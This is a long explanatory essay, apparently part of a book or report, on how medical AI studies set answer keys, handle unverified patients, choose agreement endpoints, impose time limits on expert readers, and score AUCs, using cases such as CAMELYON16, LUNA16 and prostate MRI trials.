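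A cancer can also be present but invisible on the image. *Evaluating the performance of artificial intelligence software for lung nodule detection*, a British study of chest X-ray software, scored the software against both the radiologist's report on each X-ray and later diagnoses of lung cancer by the hospital's specialist team. For each patient with cancer, a thoracic radiologist rechecked the X-ray for anything visible, so that the researchers could also score the software with the invisible cancers left out. Leaving them out is fairer to the software, but the right answer then depends partly on what one radiologist could see.

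### Experts looking at the same image

Most lung nodules are never biopsied, and no laboratory test can show whether a shadow on a CT scan is a nodule. In such cases, experts have to judge from the image, and researchers have to decide how to combine their opinions.

The most expensive method is adjudication, in which a separate panel discusses each disagreement until its members agree. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) studied photographs of the retina in people with diabetes. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, they noted that most researchers accept full consensus as the best standard but that few had compared it with the alternatives. Discussion can correct one person's slip, but it can't recover a lesion that nobody on the panel noticed, and a confident member may talk the others out of a correct answer.

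A single arbiter takes less expert time than a panel. In *Validation of a commercially available CAD-system for lung nodule detection and characterization*, one radiologist reread every CT scan without seeing the original report, and a second settled any differences between the new reading and the report. None of the radiologists saw the software's findings, so those findings could not influence the answers used to judge the software.

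*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, a Thai study of diabetic eye disease, took the agreed grade as the truth when the algorithm and the regional grader agreed on an image that had not gone to adjudication. If both made the same mistake, both were counted as correct. Discrepant analysis, which re-checks only the disagreements, has the same weakness.

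Majority voting needs no meeting, but it discards subtle findings that only one expert noticed. *Development and performance evaluation of a deep learning lung nodule detection system* instead accepted any nodule that either of two radiologists had marked, which was meant to avoid omissions but also let in each radiologist's false alarms. Using a single expert costs least, but all of that person's errors go into the answer key.

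### When the algorithm sees more than the panel

All the image-based standards can count the mistakes of the people who set them as correct answers. Suppose that 100 of 200 patients have cancer and the panel overlooks ten of them. The key then lists 90 patients as diseased and 110 as healthy, so an algorithm that gets every patient right will be scored as having ten false positives. Now suppose that two readers each miss ten cancers and raise no false alarms, but Reader A misses the same ten as the panel and Reader B misses ten others. Reader A will get a perfect score, while Reader B will be scored as having ten missed cancers and ten false positives.

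| | True sensitivity | True specificity | Scored sensitivity | Scored specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 100% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Reader A | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reader B | 90% | 100% | 89% | 91% |

Reader A appears to beat a perfect algorithm, while Reader B, who is equally good, appears much worse because B and the panel tend to miss different lesions. A bigger panel makes such errors less often, but adding radiologists won't help if they all tend to overlook the same kind of lesion.

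The advantage is larger still if the readers helped to set the reference standard. In *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System*, the reference standard was the final grade after arbitration between a primary and a secondary grader. Against that standard, the primary graders had a kappa of 0.66, the secondary graders 0.84 and the algorithm 0.47. The two groups of graders had a kappa of only 0.60 with each other. That is still 0.13 higher than the algorithm's kappa, but most of the secondary graders' lead of 0.37 over the algorithm probably reflects their part in setting the final grade.

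Outside medicine, *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) treats this as a general obstacle to showing that a model is better than people. Showing that requires an estimate of how accurate people are, which is impossible when their answers are treated as the truth, as they usually are. The paper instead puts a formal bound on the probability that a model outperforms the average human annotator. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) adds that when the right answers are very uncertain, an independent expert also scores badly and may do no better than someone labelling at random. A tie between an algorithm and doctors on such cases is therefore weak evidence that the algorithm is any good.

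### Four radiologists and 888 lung scans

LUNA16's answer key came from LIDC-IDRI, a public collection of 1,018 chest CT scans from seven academic centres. Four experienced radiologists read each scan in two phases. In the blinded phase, each worked alone and marked every suspicious lesion as a nodule of at least 3 mm, a smaller nodule or some other abnormality. In the unblinded phase, each radiologist saw the others' anonymous marks and could add, change or delete their own, but the four did not have to agree.

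Even this process left clerical errors. *The Lung Image Database Consortium (LIDC)* (2007) reports that when the collection's creators checked the first 100 scans, they found 105 possible errors in 45 of them. The radiologists corrected 101 of these, and 21 lesions no longer counted as nodules.

Setio and colleagues kept the 888 scans with thin, evenly spaced slices. They merged marks from different radiologists when the marks were closer together than the sum of their radii, and then counted how many radiologists had marked each nodule of at least 3 mm. The number of nodules in the answer key depends on how many radiologists have to agree.

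To see how this affects a score, suppose one algorithm marks exactly the 1,186 nodules that at least three radiologists marked, and another marks all 2,290.

| Radiologists who must agree | Nodules in the key | Cautious algorithm's sensitivity | Eager algorithm's false positives per scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 2,290 | 52% | 0 |
| At least two | 1,602 | 74% | 0.8 |
| At least three | 1,186 | 100% | 1.2 |
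| All four | 777 | 100% | 1.7 |

With the same marks, the cautious algorithm misses either nearly half the nodules or none of them, depending on how many radiologists must agree that something is a nodule. If all four must agree, it misses none, but 409 of its marks count as false positives, about one for every two scans.

Setio and colleagues required three of the four radiologists to agree. They ignored an algorithm's marks on lesions that fewer than three radiologists had called nodules, on nodules under 3 mm and on other abnormalities, counting them neither as hits nor as false positives. Under that rule, the eager algorithm has no false positives and ties with the cautious one. The rule is reasonable, since an algorithm shouldn't be penalized for finding something that two radiologists also called a nodule. But it means that a false positive in LUNA16 is a mark where none of the four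 radiologists had recorded anything, and a few of those marks turned out to be nodules that all four had missed.

The counts also give the radiologists' average sensitivity against their own answer key, which is about 91%. It can't be lower than 75%, because a nodule enters the key only if at least three of the four marked it. A fifth radiologist of equal skill would have no guaranteed minimum, and would not have seen the others' marks before finishing. An algorithm with a sensitivity of 91% on LUNA16 has therefore not simply matched a radiologist who reads alone. The radiologists often disagreed even after seeing one another's marks, and 688 of the 2,290 nodules (30%) were marked by only one of them.

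LIDC-IDRI's radiologists also rated how likely each nodule was to be cancer, from 1 to 5. These ratings are opinions not confirmed by pathology, as *Fusion of Radiomics and Gated Graph Attention Network* acknowledges. That study counted a nodule as benign if the median rating was 2 or less and malignant if it was 4 or more, and excluded the rest from the score. A model that does well on such a test agrees with radiologists about the nodules they found easy to classify, but it may still be wrong about which ones were cancer.

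### One classifier, two answer keys

Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, scored the same decisions against two expert answer keys. They asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without help from a deliberately mediocre classifier. The X-rays came from a public collection graded from 0 to 4, where 0 is healthy, 1 is doubtful and 2 to 4 are diseased. By those grades, 25 knees were healthy and 25 diseased.

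A radiologist and two trainee radiologists then regraded the images without seeing the public labels or the classifier's output, and met to settle their disagreements. Of the 25 knees originally labelled healthy, they regraded 14 as doubtful and five as diseased. Of the 25 originally labelled diseased, they regraded nine as doubtful and none as healthy. Baltay and colleagues report enough counts to calculate the classifier's score against each set of labels.

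| Answer key | Images | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public labels | 50 | 68% | 72% | 70% |
| Panel, doubtful knees left out | 27 | 71% | 100% | 78% |
| Panel, doubtful knees counted as healthy | 50 | 71% | 69% | 70% |
| Panel, doubtful knees counted as diseased | 50 | 55% | 100% | 60% |

The classifier had seven false positives against the public labels. The panel called three of those knees diseased and the other four doubtful, so none of the seven counts as a false positive when the doubtful knees are left out. A program that called every knee diseased would also get 78%, the figure that looks like the best result in the table, because 21 of the remaining 27 knees were diseased.

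The classifier also appeared less useful. By the public labels, its help raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%, a statistically significant gain. On the panel's 27 clear-cut images, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not significant in the main analysis. Most of this difference came from leaving out the doubtful knees, since the gain on those 27 images was not significant by the public labels either. The classifier had mostly helped the students guess how the public labels classified doubtful knees.

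The panel's answer key was not clearly better than the public one. Before they met, its three members had a kappa of only 0.18 on the five-grade scale, and their grades showed more disease on average than the public labels. The study used 50 images and an artificial mix of errors, so the size of the changes means little for other tests. It shows, however, that two credible answer keys can differ on more than half the cases, and that the treatment of doubtful cases can change an algorithm's accuracy by 18 percentage points.

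### Patients who never had a biopsy

A study can confirm its positive cases with tissue and still not know whether many of its negative cases are truly negative, as happened with the men who had no biopsy in the UK comparison with original radiology reports. This is called partial verification, and the error it causes is verification bias. In Huang and colleagues' study, a man counts as positive only on tissue evidence, but he can count as negative based on a biopsy, a report that lists no lesion, a low suspicion score or a reassuring phrase in the report.

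The bias favours whoever decided which patients had a biopsy. Most cancers that the original radiologist missed are missing from the answer key, so the radiologist's sensitivity looks close to 100%.

This problem affects many of the scans in *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Prostate Cancer Detection on MRI* (Saha, Bosma and colleagues, 2025), a protocol for testing PI-CAI-2B, a successor to the PI-CAI algorithm, on 2,010 scans from three trials. PRIME enrolled men with suspected cancer in 11 countries, while STHLM3-MRI in Stockholm and IP1-PROSTAGRAM in London were screening trials. In PRIME, 33% of men had no biopsy or follow-up, compared with 67% in Stockholm and 59% in London.

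The protocol assumes, based on earlier studies, that about 3% of men with a negative MRI have a significant cancer. At that rate, about seven of the 229 unverified men in London would have one, in addition to the roughly 16 known cases among all 391 men. If that assumption is right, the radiologists' true sensitivity there was at most about 70%.

Researchers have two main ways to correct for this. One is inverse probability weighting, which Huang and colleagues plan to use. It gives extra weight to the few men with low suspicion scores who did have a biopsy. If one in ten of the men with low scores had a biopsy, each man who did counts as ten. This works only if the men who had a biopsy resemble those who didn't, and they may not, because doctors presumably had a reason for choosing them.

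Saha and colleagues use multiple imputation. They start from the 3%, adjust it for each unverified man's age and PSA (the blood test for prostate cancer), and use the resulting probability to fill in his missing diagnosis at random. They do this 100 times and average the AUCs, widening the confidence interval to account for uncertainty in the imputed diagnoses. This gives a more realistic AUC, but it can't show whether the algorithm found cancers that the radiologists missed. The simulated cancers are assigned using age and PSA, regardless of the algorithm's findings on the scans.

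### Measuring agreement instead of accuracy

Saha and colleagues' primary endpoint, the result on which a study's main conclusion rests, was how often the algorithm agreed with the standard-of-care diagnosis. That diagnosis was the pathologist's finding if there was a biopsy, and otherwise the consensus of at least two expert radiologists who knew the patient's history. This endpoint let them include every man. Measuring accuracy would have meant dropping those without a valid reference standard, who mostly had negative scans. They also thought it was more relevant to a hospital to know whether the software could stand in for an average radiologist.

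The algorithm passes if it agrees with the standard-of-care diagnosis about as often as a randomly chosen radiologist would. To estimate how often a radiologist would agree, Saha and colleagues used the 62 readers of the PI-CAI panel, counting a PI-RADS score of 3 or more as positive. Those readers agreed with the diagnosis for 89.5% of men with significant cancer and 58.1% of men without. With significant cancer in 30% of the PRIME men, the expected agreement is 0.30 × 89.5% + 0.70 × 58.1%, or 67.5%. The margin is 5 percentage points, so the lower end of the algorithm's confidence interval must be above 62.5%.

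That bar is so low that a program calling every man healthy would pass. In PRIME, it would agree with the diagnosis for the 70% of men without known cancer, with a confidence interval starting at about 66%. It would also pass in both screening trials, where cancer was rarer. The program would pass because simple agreement counts every man equally, and most of the men were healthy.

The choice of threshold also helps the algorithm. The panel's agreement was low because radiologists accept many false alarms to avoid missing cancers, whereas the algorithm used the threshold that maximises the sum of sensitivity and specificity. In the protocol's simulation, a mediocre system with an AUC of 0.75 reached 70.0% agreement at that threshold, while a nearly perfect system with an AUC of 0.99 reached only 69.9% at the radiologists' specificity.

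The published results easily exceeded the required threshold. *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI* (Hall, 2026), a trade-press report, gives the algorithm's agreement as 83% in PRIME and 87.7% in London, compared with 67.4% and 72.8% for "unassisted" radiologists. The radiologists' figures are almost identical to the 67.5% and 73.0% that the protocol had projected from the PI-CAI panel, so they are most likely projections too, not results from radiologists reading these men's scans. In London, about 4% of the men had known cancer, so calling every man healthy would have given about 96% agreement.

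The AUCs that Hall reports, from 0.84 to 0.89, are better evidence than the agreement figures that the algorithm can tell diseased men from healthy ones. The agreement figures support a narrower claim, that the software would usually reach the same conclusion as the existing service. They can't show that it would do better, because a cancer that both expert radiologists overlooked counts as a disagreement if the algorithm flags it and as a success if the algorithm overlooks it too.

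## Setting a time limit for the expert panel

After settling the cases and the answer key, researchers have to decide how long the doctors may spend reading. A pathologist who has an afternoon for one slide will find deposits they would miss with a hundred slides waiting. Scores from unlimited reading therefore tend to overstate how well doctors read on a normal day at the hospital, and a time limit is meant to correct for that.

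The time limit affects only the experts, because software reads the thousandth image the same way it read the first. A limit that is too tight can therefore give the software an advantage it would not have in a hospital.

### Finding the ordinary pace

The natural time limit is the time doctors already take per case, but this varies a great deal between doctors. In *Reading Times of Common Musculoskeletal MRI Examinations*, a survey of 144 radiologists, reported times for the same kind of joint scan varied widely, and two radiologists reported 53 to 60 minutes. Measured times vary too. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, six readers working without software had median times per case ranging from 2.1 to 9 seconds. A five-second limit would hardly have affected the fastest reader, but it would have cut the slowest one short on more than half the cases. The slowest reader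 spent 40 seconds or more on a quarter of the cases, presumably the difficult ones.

Hospital software logs are a better guide to reading time than surveys. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) used data from a trial in the English breast screening programme, where 360 experts examined the mammograms of more than a million women at their own pace. The median time was 36 seconds per woman, but the mean was 69 seconds, because some cases took much longer. For a reader study of 100 women, the mean gives a time limit of almost two hours, which is closer to what these experts would have used than the one hour the median gives.

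A time limit on the whole batch constrains readers less than a limit on each image, because they can save time on the easy images and spend it on the hard ones, as they would at work.

Researchers without such logs can ask a few doctors to try the task first, or they can base each reader's limit on how fast that reader works without time pressure. Psychologists who study visual search have used both uniform and individual limits, according to *Time pressure and reward value’s influence on visual search performance and behavior*, and with both, people under pressure work faster but less accurately. Individual limits put everyone under about the same strain. A uniform limit is harder on slow readers, but the same is true in hospitals that give every doctor the same amount of work.

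### CAMELYON16: 129 slides in two hours

The organisers of CAMELYON16 collected slides of lymph nodes from 399 breast cancer patients at two Dutch hospitals. They gave the competing teams 270 scanned slides with the metastases outlined, and kept the other 129 for the test. Of the test slides, 80 had no metastasis, 22 had a macrometastasis (at least 2 mm across) and 27 had nothing larger than a micrometastasis. By November 2016, 23 teams had submitted 32 algorithms.

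The organisers thought that reading without a time limit would not fairly measure routine accuracy. The published methods explain the choice of limit in one sentence, citing preliminary experiments with four pathologists that put a realistic time for the 129 slides at two hours, or about 56 seconds per slide.

Eleven pathologists then read the test slides with that limit. Ten were in practice, one was a trainee, and three had a special interest in breast disease. All were volunteers who knew the purpose of the exercise. They could exceed the limit without penalty, and everyone could finish the set. The fastest took 72 minutes and the slowest 180, or about 33 and 84 seconds per slide. They used ordinary microscopes because most pathologists still diagnose that way. They had one slide per patient, with the standard stain, and rated it on a five-step scale from definitely normal to definitely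 tumour. The organisers counted ratings of equivocal, the middle step, or higher as positive.

The organisers also asked another pathologist, with over ten years' experience, to mark every metastasis on the same slides at high magnification, working on a computer screen with no time limit. This took about 30 hours, or 14 minutes per slide. This pathologist was not one of the two who had checked the answer key.

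| | Panel with a time limit | Pathologist without a time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | 11 | 1 |
| Slides seen | On glass, by microscope | As scans, on a screen |
| Task | Rate each slide | Mark every metastasis, then classify each slide |
| Time for 129 slides | Median 2 hours | About 30 hours |
| Sensitivity | 62.8% | 93.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.7% |
| AUC | 0.810 | 0.966 |

The best algorithm, from a team at Harvard and MIT, had an AUC of 0.994. The top five algorithms averaged 0.960, and seven of the 32 were statistically significantly better than the panel. The best panel member had an AUC of 0.884 and the worst 0.738. The best algorithm's lead over the pathologist who had no time limit was small, and their confidence intervals overlapped (0.983 to 0.999 for the algorithm, 0.927 to 0.998 for the pathologist).

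The average panel member missed about 18 of the 49 diseased slides, and about 17 of those had only micrometastases, the smaller deposits. The panel's members found 92.9% of the slides with a macrometastasis but only 38.3% of those with just micrometastases, and even the best member missed more than a third of the slides in the second group. The best algorithms and the best panel members did about equally well on macrometastases, so the algorithms' advantage came almost entirely from finding small deposits.

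The pathologist without a time limit missed only three diseased slides but 27.6% of the metastases, because many slides had several and finding one is enough to classify a slide correctly. The missed metastases showed up only with the extra stain. Even unlimited time would not have guaranteed finding them all with the standard stain, so the pathologist's score of 72.4% is closer to the most a person could find by eye than to a full count of the metastases. The best algorithm found the same share with a single false mark on the 80 healthy slides, and it found more when the organisers allowed a few more false marks.

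Babak Ehteshami Bejnordi, who led the study, explained both comparisons in an interview, *Deep Learning Algorithms Can Detect Spread of Breast Cancer To Lymph Nodes* (2017). But when asked what clinicians and patients should take away, he said the algorithms can detect the spread "as well as or better than pathologists" and did not mention the time limit. With the limit included, the claim is that seven algorithms did better than pathologists who had about a minute per slide, and that the best ones did about as well as one pathologist who had 14 minutes per slide.

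### How much of the gap comes from the clock

The pathologist who worked without a time limit had an AUC 0.156 higher than the panel's mean. The time limit may not explain all of this gap, because it was not the only difference between the two arms of the study.

The panel and the pathologist who worked without a time limit were different people, so a difference in skill could explain much of the gap in AUC between them. The best and worst panel members differed by 0.146, almost as much as that gap. Skill could explain all of it only if the unhurried pathologist was better than everyone on the panel, because even the best panel member scored 0.082 lower, about half the gap. The confidence interval around the unhurried pathologist's AUC doesn't help here, because it allows for a different choice of slides but not for a different choice of pathologist.

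The tasks also differed. A pathologist who has to mark every metastasis must search the whole section systematically, while one who only has to say whether there is any tumour can stop at the first deposit or give up after a quick look. The pathologist without a time limit also worked on a screen, which may make it easier to cover a slide completely than a microscope does, although it might be harder for someone who has used a microscope for decades.

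The pattern of errors doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Hurried readers would probably miss small deposits, because a cluster of cells well under a millimetre wide is easy to overlook unless the reader searches the node at high magnification. So would readers who don't have to mark each deposit or who search the slide less systematically. Specificity doesn't help distinguish them either, because it was close to 100% in both arms.

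Habit may also have lowered the panel's score. In Dutch practice, a slide that looks negative must go on to the extra stain, so a pathologist can leave a doubtful slide as negative. The organisers acknowledge that pathologists may rely on this. The exercise had no further check, so the panel's 62.8% is the sensitivity of only the first of the two steps that patients in the Netherlands would have had.

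The organisers also caution that a pathologist would normally examine sections from several levels of each node, not one. Micrometastases were much more common in the test set than in practice, which matters a great deal because the panel found so few of them. The algorithms had learned only to tell breast cancer from normal tissue, so they might miss a lymphoma or an infection that a pathologist should notice while reading the same slide. The organisers add that reading 129 slides in two hours doesn't represent the pace of work elsewhere, and that more time might have improved the panel's accuracy.

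### What happens when doctors read faster

A better way to isolate the effect of time is to have the same doctors read at different speeds. Evgeniya Sokolovskaya and colleagues did this with five radiologists at a teaching hospital in New Jersey. They first measured each radiologist's usual reporting time for CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis. Each radiologist then reported 12 scans at that speed and 12 others, of similar difficulty, twice as fast. The radiologists made major misses in six of 60 scans (10%) at normal speed and 16 of 60 (27%) at the faster speed. Four of the five missed more at the faster speed.

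This is the clearest evidence that forced speed causes misses, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. With 60 scans at each speed, the true increase could be anywhere from about 3 to 30 percentage points, even if we generously assume that 60 reports by five people are as informative as 60 by different people. In *Increasing Speed Of Radiology Interpretations Increases Interpretation Errors* (2015), an interview about the study, Sokolovskaya called for a larger study at several hospitals, with a mix of cases closer to the normal workload. Other studies of the question are about as small. Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* reports that a review by the radiologists Muroff and Berlin found many papers based on a few radiologists and a limited number of scans.

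Reading faster doesn't always make readers worse. Whitaker and Cox's *An investigation to ascertain whether or not time pressure influences the accuracy* describes an experiment by Edwards and colleagues in which 14 radiologists read three batches of 30 images at different speeds. They made fewer false positives under time pressure. Nearly all of them finished in half their original time, but they said they could not have kept up that pace.

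Whitaker and Cox's own pilot study had an even odder result. They divided 21 student radiographers into three groups and showed each group the same 30 X-rays of bones and joints.

| Time per image | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 82.9% | 79.7% | 85.5% |
| 30 seconds | 78.2% | 83.4% | 73.7% |
| Unlimited | 74.5% | 75.8% | 73.3% |

The fastest group was the most accurate, mainly because it raised fewer false alarms. None of the differences was statistically significant, and with seven students in each group, a single weak student could have produced much of the trend. The slowest student in the unlimited group was also the least accurate. Whitaker and Cox suggest that people with more time may dwell on doubtful areas until they convince themselves they see an abnormality. That is plausible for students, but it isn't a good reason to expect an experienced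 radiologist to do better in 15 seconds than with more time.

In the best recent experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 images, ten of them under a 10-second countdown. At least two weeks later, the experts repeated all 20 with an algorithm's estimate on the screen. Rosbach and colleagues matched the two sets of ten images for difficulty and randomised which set and which time condition each expert began with.

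Without the algorithm, the experts' average error was 13.6 percentage points with no countdown and 15.3 with one. Rosbach and colleagues call the difference significant (p = 0.045), but they used a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that pressure can only make people worse. A two-sided test would give about 0.09. When the researchers analysed the aided and unaided rounds together, the effect of time pressure was not significant (p = 0.19). So giving experts ten seconds instead of unlimited time made them only slightly worse at this task, if at all.

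The countdown had a clearer effect on how much the experts relied on the algorithm. On a scale where 0 means ignoring its estimate and 1 means adopting it, they averaged 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it. A time limit in a study of assisted reading may change both how much doctors see and how much they defer to the software. Rosbach and colleagues also warn that pressure in a clinic comes from the number of cases rather than a countdown, so people may react differently there.

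Evidence from real clinics is harder to interpret because nobody assigns the reading speeds. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* describes a comparison of reports with errors and matched reports without them. CT reports with errors took 25.8 minutes on average, and those without took 25.0. For X-rays, the averages were 1.2 and 1.0 minutes. Neither difference was significant, but the samples of 27 CT examinations and 30 X-rays were too small to rule out a difference of several minutes for CT.

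AuntMinnie's *Higher neuro reading volume leads to more diagnostic errors* reports that neuroradiologists read an average of 46.6 examinations in shifts with an error and 34.1 in shifts without one. This difference alone isn't strong evidence against rushing, because a radiologist who reads 37% more scans has 37% more chances to make a mistake, and would have more shifts with errors even if the risk per scan stayed the same.

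The English screening data are much larger. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues tracked experts through sessions without a break of 20 minutes or more. The mean time per woman fell from 73.7 seconds at the start to 55.1 seconds by the 200th woman. The share of women recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, while the share of cancers found did not change noticeably, so the experts raised fewer false alarms.

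The experts chose these speeds themselves, which may explain the contrast with Sokolovskaya's radiologists, who had to finish in half the time. An expert who chooses to speed up may be doing so because the work is going well. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the experts stopped searching sooner and became less willing to call a mammogram suspicious. In screening mammography, where readers recall many healthy women, this shift can do very little harm. It would do more harm in CAMELYON16, where the panel already raised almost no false alarms and missed many tumours.

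These studies make it likely that the time limit lowered the panel's sensitivity to small metastases, but they don't show that it caused the whole gap. Sokolovskaya's readers had half their usual time, while CAMELYON16's panel had about a fifteenth of the time the unhurried pathologist used. None of these experiments had pathologists search the same slides for metastases at both a hurried and an unhurried pace.

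### Timed examinations for software

Some researchers have borrowed a time limit from medical examinations. Until 2025, trainee radiologists in the UK sat a "rapid reporting" paper as part of the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists (FRCR). They had 35 minutes for 30 X-rays, or 70 seconds each, and had to get at least 27 right. Because the examiners chose this limit, researchers who use it can't be accused of setting one to suit their algorithm.

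Shelmerdine, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists*, gave ten mock papers to a commercial algorithm and to 26 radiologists who had passed the real examination the year before. The radiologists read the images remotely and were responsible for keeping to the 35-minute limit themselves. The algorithm could not interpret 41 of the 300 images, including some of the spine and abdomen. With those images left out, it was right 79.5% of the time and passed two papers, while the average radiologist was right 84.8% of the time and passed four. Its sensitivity was similar to theirs (83.6% against 84.1%), but its specificity was much lower (75.2% against 87.3%).

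If the omitted images are marked wrong, as a human candidate's blanks would be, the algorithm got 206 of the 300 right and would have failed all ten papers, with a best score of 26 out of 30.

The radiologists were still more accurate than a commercial product when limited to 70 seconds per image, so a tight limit does not always favour software. But this was a 2022 product that could detect seven kinds of abnormality, and X-rays of bones and chests usually need less searching than a lymph node slide.

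In July 2025 a paper of 25 short cases replaced rapid reporting in the examination, according to *Radiology AI training and assessment*. Candidates now write a report on each X-ray and recommend what to do next. In June 2026 the company Harrison.ai gave its model a mock examination in this style. The model had a median score of 86.5, against a pass mark of 73.2, and none of the other models that the company tested passed, according to its announcement, *Harrison.ai releases Harrison.Rad 1.5* (2026). The company did not report a time limit. A limit would hardly matter to software, but it changes how doctors perform, so a study has to test doctors under the limit before anyone can compare the two. The pass mark is only the lowest acceptable score, so it doesn't show how well doctors at work would do.

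### Choosing how to enforce the limit

A hard cap is the simplest limit to describe and repeat, because everyone faces the same conditions. The pathologists in *A Comparative Study of Rapid Fresh Pathology Imaging and Standard FFPE H&E* had at most five minutes for each case, and the nine doctors in the chest X-ray study of lung blood pressure had at most five seconds for each image. However, a cap per case interferes most with hard cases, where extra time helps most. Researchers also have to decide before the study how to score a case that the reader hasn't finished. If they count it as negative, the reader's score will partly reflect the cap.

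CAMELYON16's flexible time limit avoids unfinished cases and is closer to the pressure of a normal day, when a pathologist who falls behind works late. But the slowest panel member took two and a half times as long as the fastest, so the panel's mean score doesn't correspond to any one reading speed. The organisers could have asked the pathologists to note which slide they had reached at two hours, then compared each pathologist's readings before and after that point.

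Researchers can also let readers take as long as they like and record their times. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* reports these times for every reader. In *The Hidden Variable in Radiological Accuracy*, which compares monitors in emergency departments, the researchers set no limit so that artificial time pressure would not obscure the effect of the monitors, and they asked doctors to keep to their usual pace. Having no limit is a good choice when the study is not about time.

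In a comparison with an algorithm, however, readers with no time limit may take more care than they do at work, because they know someone will score them, or less care, because no patient will be harmed. Recording their times may put them under pressure. Whitaker and Cox thought this might have happened to their unlimited group, who could also see the faster students leaving. If the readers' normal speed has been measured, the recorded times should at least show whether they worked at about that speed.

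None of these arrangements reveals how much the limit itself changed the result. For that, the same readers have to work at both speeds.

### The same pathologists at two speeds

A follow-up to CAMELYON16 could use 12 pathologists and 120 slides: 40 with only micrometastases, 20 with a macrometastasis and 60 without tumour. The researchers would divide the slides into two sets of 60, A and B, each with half the slides of each kind. Every pathologist would read every slide twice, once without a time limit and once with a limit of 56 minutes per set, the same pace as in CAMELYON16. A computer would randomly assign the pathologists to four groups of three.

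| Group | First round | Second round, at least a month later |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A with limit, then B without | A without limit, then B with |
| 2 | B without limit, then A with | B with limit, then A without |
| 3 | B with limit, then A without | B without limit, then A with |
| 4 | A without limit, then B with | A with limit, then B without |

In each round, half the pathologists read set A with the time limit and the other half read it without. Half do the timed slides first and half do them last, so that neither tiredness nor practice consistently favours one condition. The pathologists should use the same medium in both conditions, either glass or screens, and do the same task, rating each slide. The two arms of CAMELYON16 were hard to compare because they differed in medium and task.

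The slides also need a different random order for each pathologist. The English screening experts recalled fewer women the longer they worked, and *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) re-analysed six earlier reader studies to look for similar changes within a session. If every pathologist saw the micrometastases late in the session, any such change in their reading would look like a property of the slides.

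The other danger is that readers remember cases from an earlier round. Rosbach and colleagues left two weeks between rounds. *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities* left a month, but its six radiologists read every chest X-ray four times, the order of the cases was not randomised, and the analysis did not correct for repeated exposure. In the design above, the researchers can check for memory effects by analysing the first round alone, in which each slide has six timed readings and six untimed ones from pathologists who have never seen it. If the effect of time is much larger in the first round than in both rounds combined, some pathologists probably remembered slides from one round to the next.

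The main result would be the gain in sensitivity on the 40 slides with only micrometastases. In CAMELYON16 the panel found 38% of such slides. The unhurried pathologist missed three diseased slides in all, and so found at least 24 of the 27 with only micrometastases, or 89%. The gap is therefore at least 51 percentage points. Suppose that the benefit of extra time varies with a standard deviation of 10 points between pathologists and 20 points between slides. The average gain would then have a standard error of about 5 points, and the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 15 points. It could therefore probably detect the effect of time even if time explained only a third of the gap. The same 12 people would read the same 40 slides, so the analysis would have to be MRMC, which allows for variation among both readers and cases.

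The other slides serve as checks. The panel already found 93% of the macrometastases when working quickly, so extra time should make little difference to that figure. A large improvement would suggest that the untimed pathologists were taking more care in general, not just searching longer. The 60 healthy slides give 720 readings at each speed, and at CAMELYON16's specificity about 11 of them would be false alarms. That is enough to notice if the number doubled or tripled when pathologists had time to dwell on doubtful cells.

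Most of the panel's time would go to the untimed readings. If a pathologist takes four minutes per slide without a limit, the 120 slides take eight hours, spread over several days, and the timed readings add nearly two. The whole panel would need about 120 hours, compared with roughly 50 for all the human reading in CAMELYON16. If the budget doesn't cover this, the researchers could run only the first round, which takes half the time and removes the problem of pathologists remembering slides. However, each pathologist would then read different slides at the two speeds, and the estimate would be less precise.

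The algorithm needs to read the 120 slides only once. The researchers can then compare it with the same 12 pathologists at both speeds, using a time limit they set before anyone saw a score.

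## Scoring the readers and the algorithm

After the reading sessions, researchers have to turn the doctors' ratings and the algorithm's scores into numbers they can compare. The algorithm can look better than it is because its scores are more finely graded than the doctors' ratings, and because studies usually compare a panel of doctors with a single algorithm.

### How a coarse rating scale lowers the AUC

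The pathologists in CAMELYON16 rated each lymph node slide on a five-step scale. If a pathologist uses only the two ends of the scale, definitely normal and definitely tumour, the ratings give a single operating point. The ROC curve is then two straight lines, one from the bottom left corner to that point and one from there to the top right corner.

The area under those lines follows from counting pairs. With sensitivity s and specificity p, the reader ranks a diseased slide above a healthy one in s × p of all pairs. The two slides tie if the reader calls both positive or both negative, which happens in s(1 − p) + (1 − s)p of the pairs, and each tie earns half a point. The sum simplifies to

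AUC = (s + p) / 2

For the CAMELYON16 panel, averaging sensitivity and specificity gives (0.628 + 0.985) / 2 = 0.807, and the organisers reported 0.810. The pathologist who worked without a time limit had 93.8% sensitivity and 98.7% specificity, which average 0.963, and the reported figure was 0.966. Using the readers' ratings instead of only their yes-or-no calls therefore barely changed the scores. The best algorithm's 0.994 came from finely graded scores, so some of its 0.184 lead over the panel comes from the finer scale.

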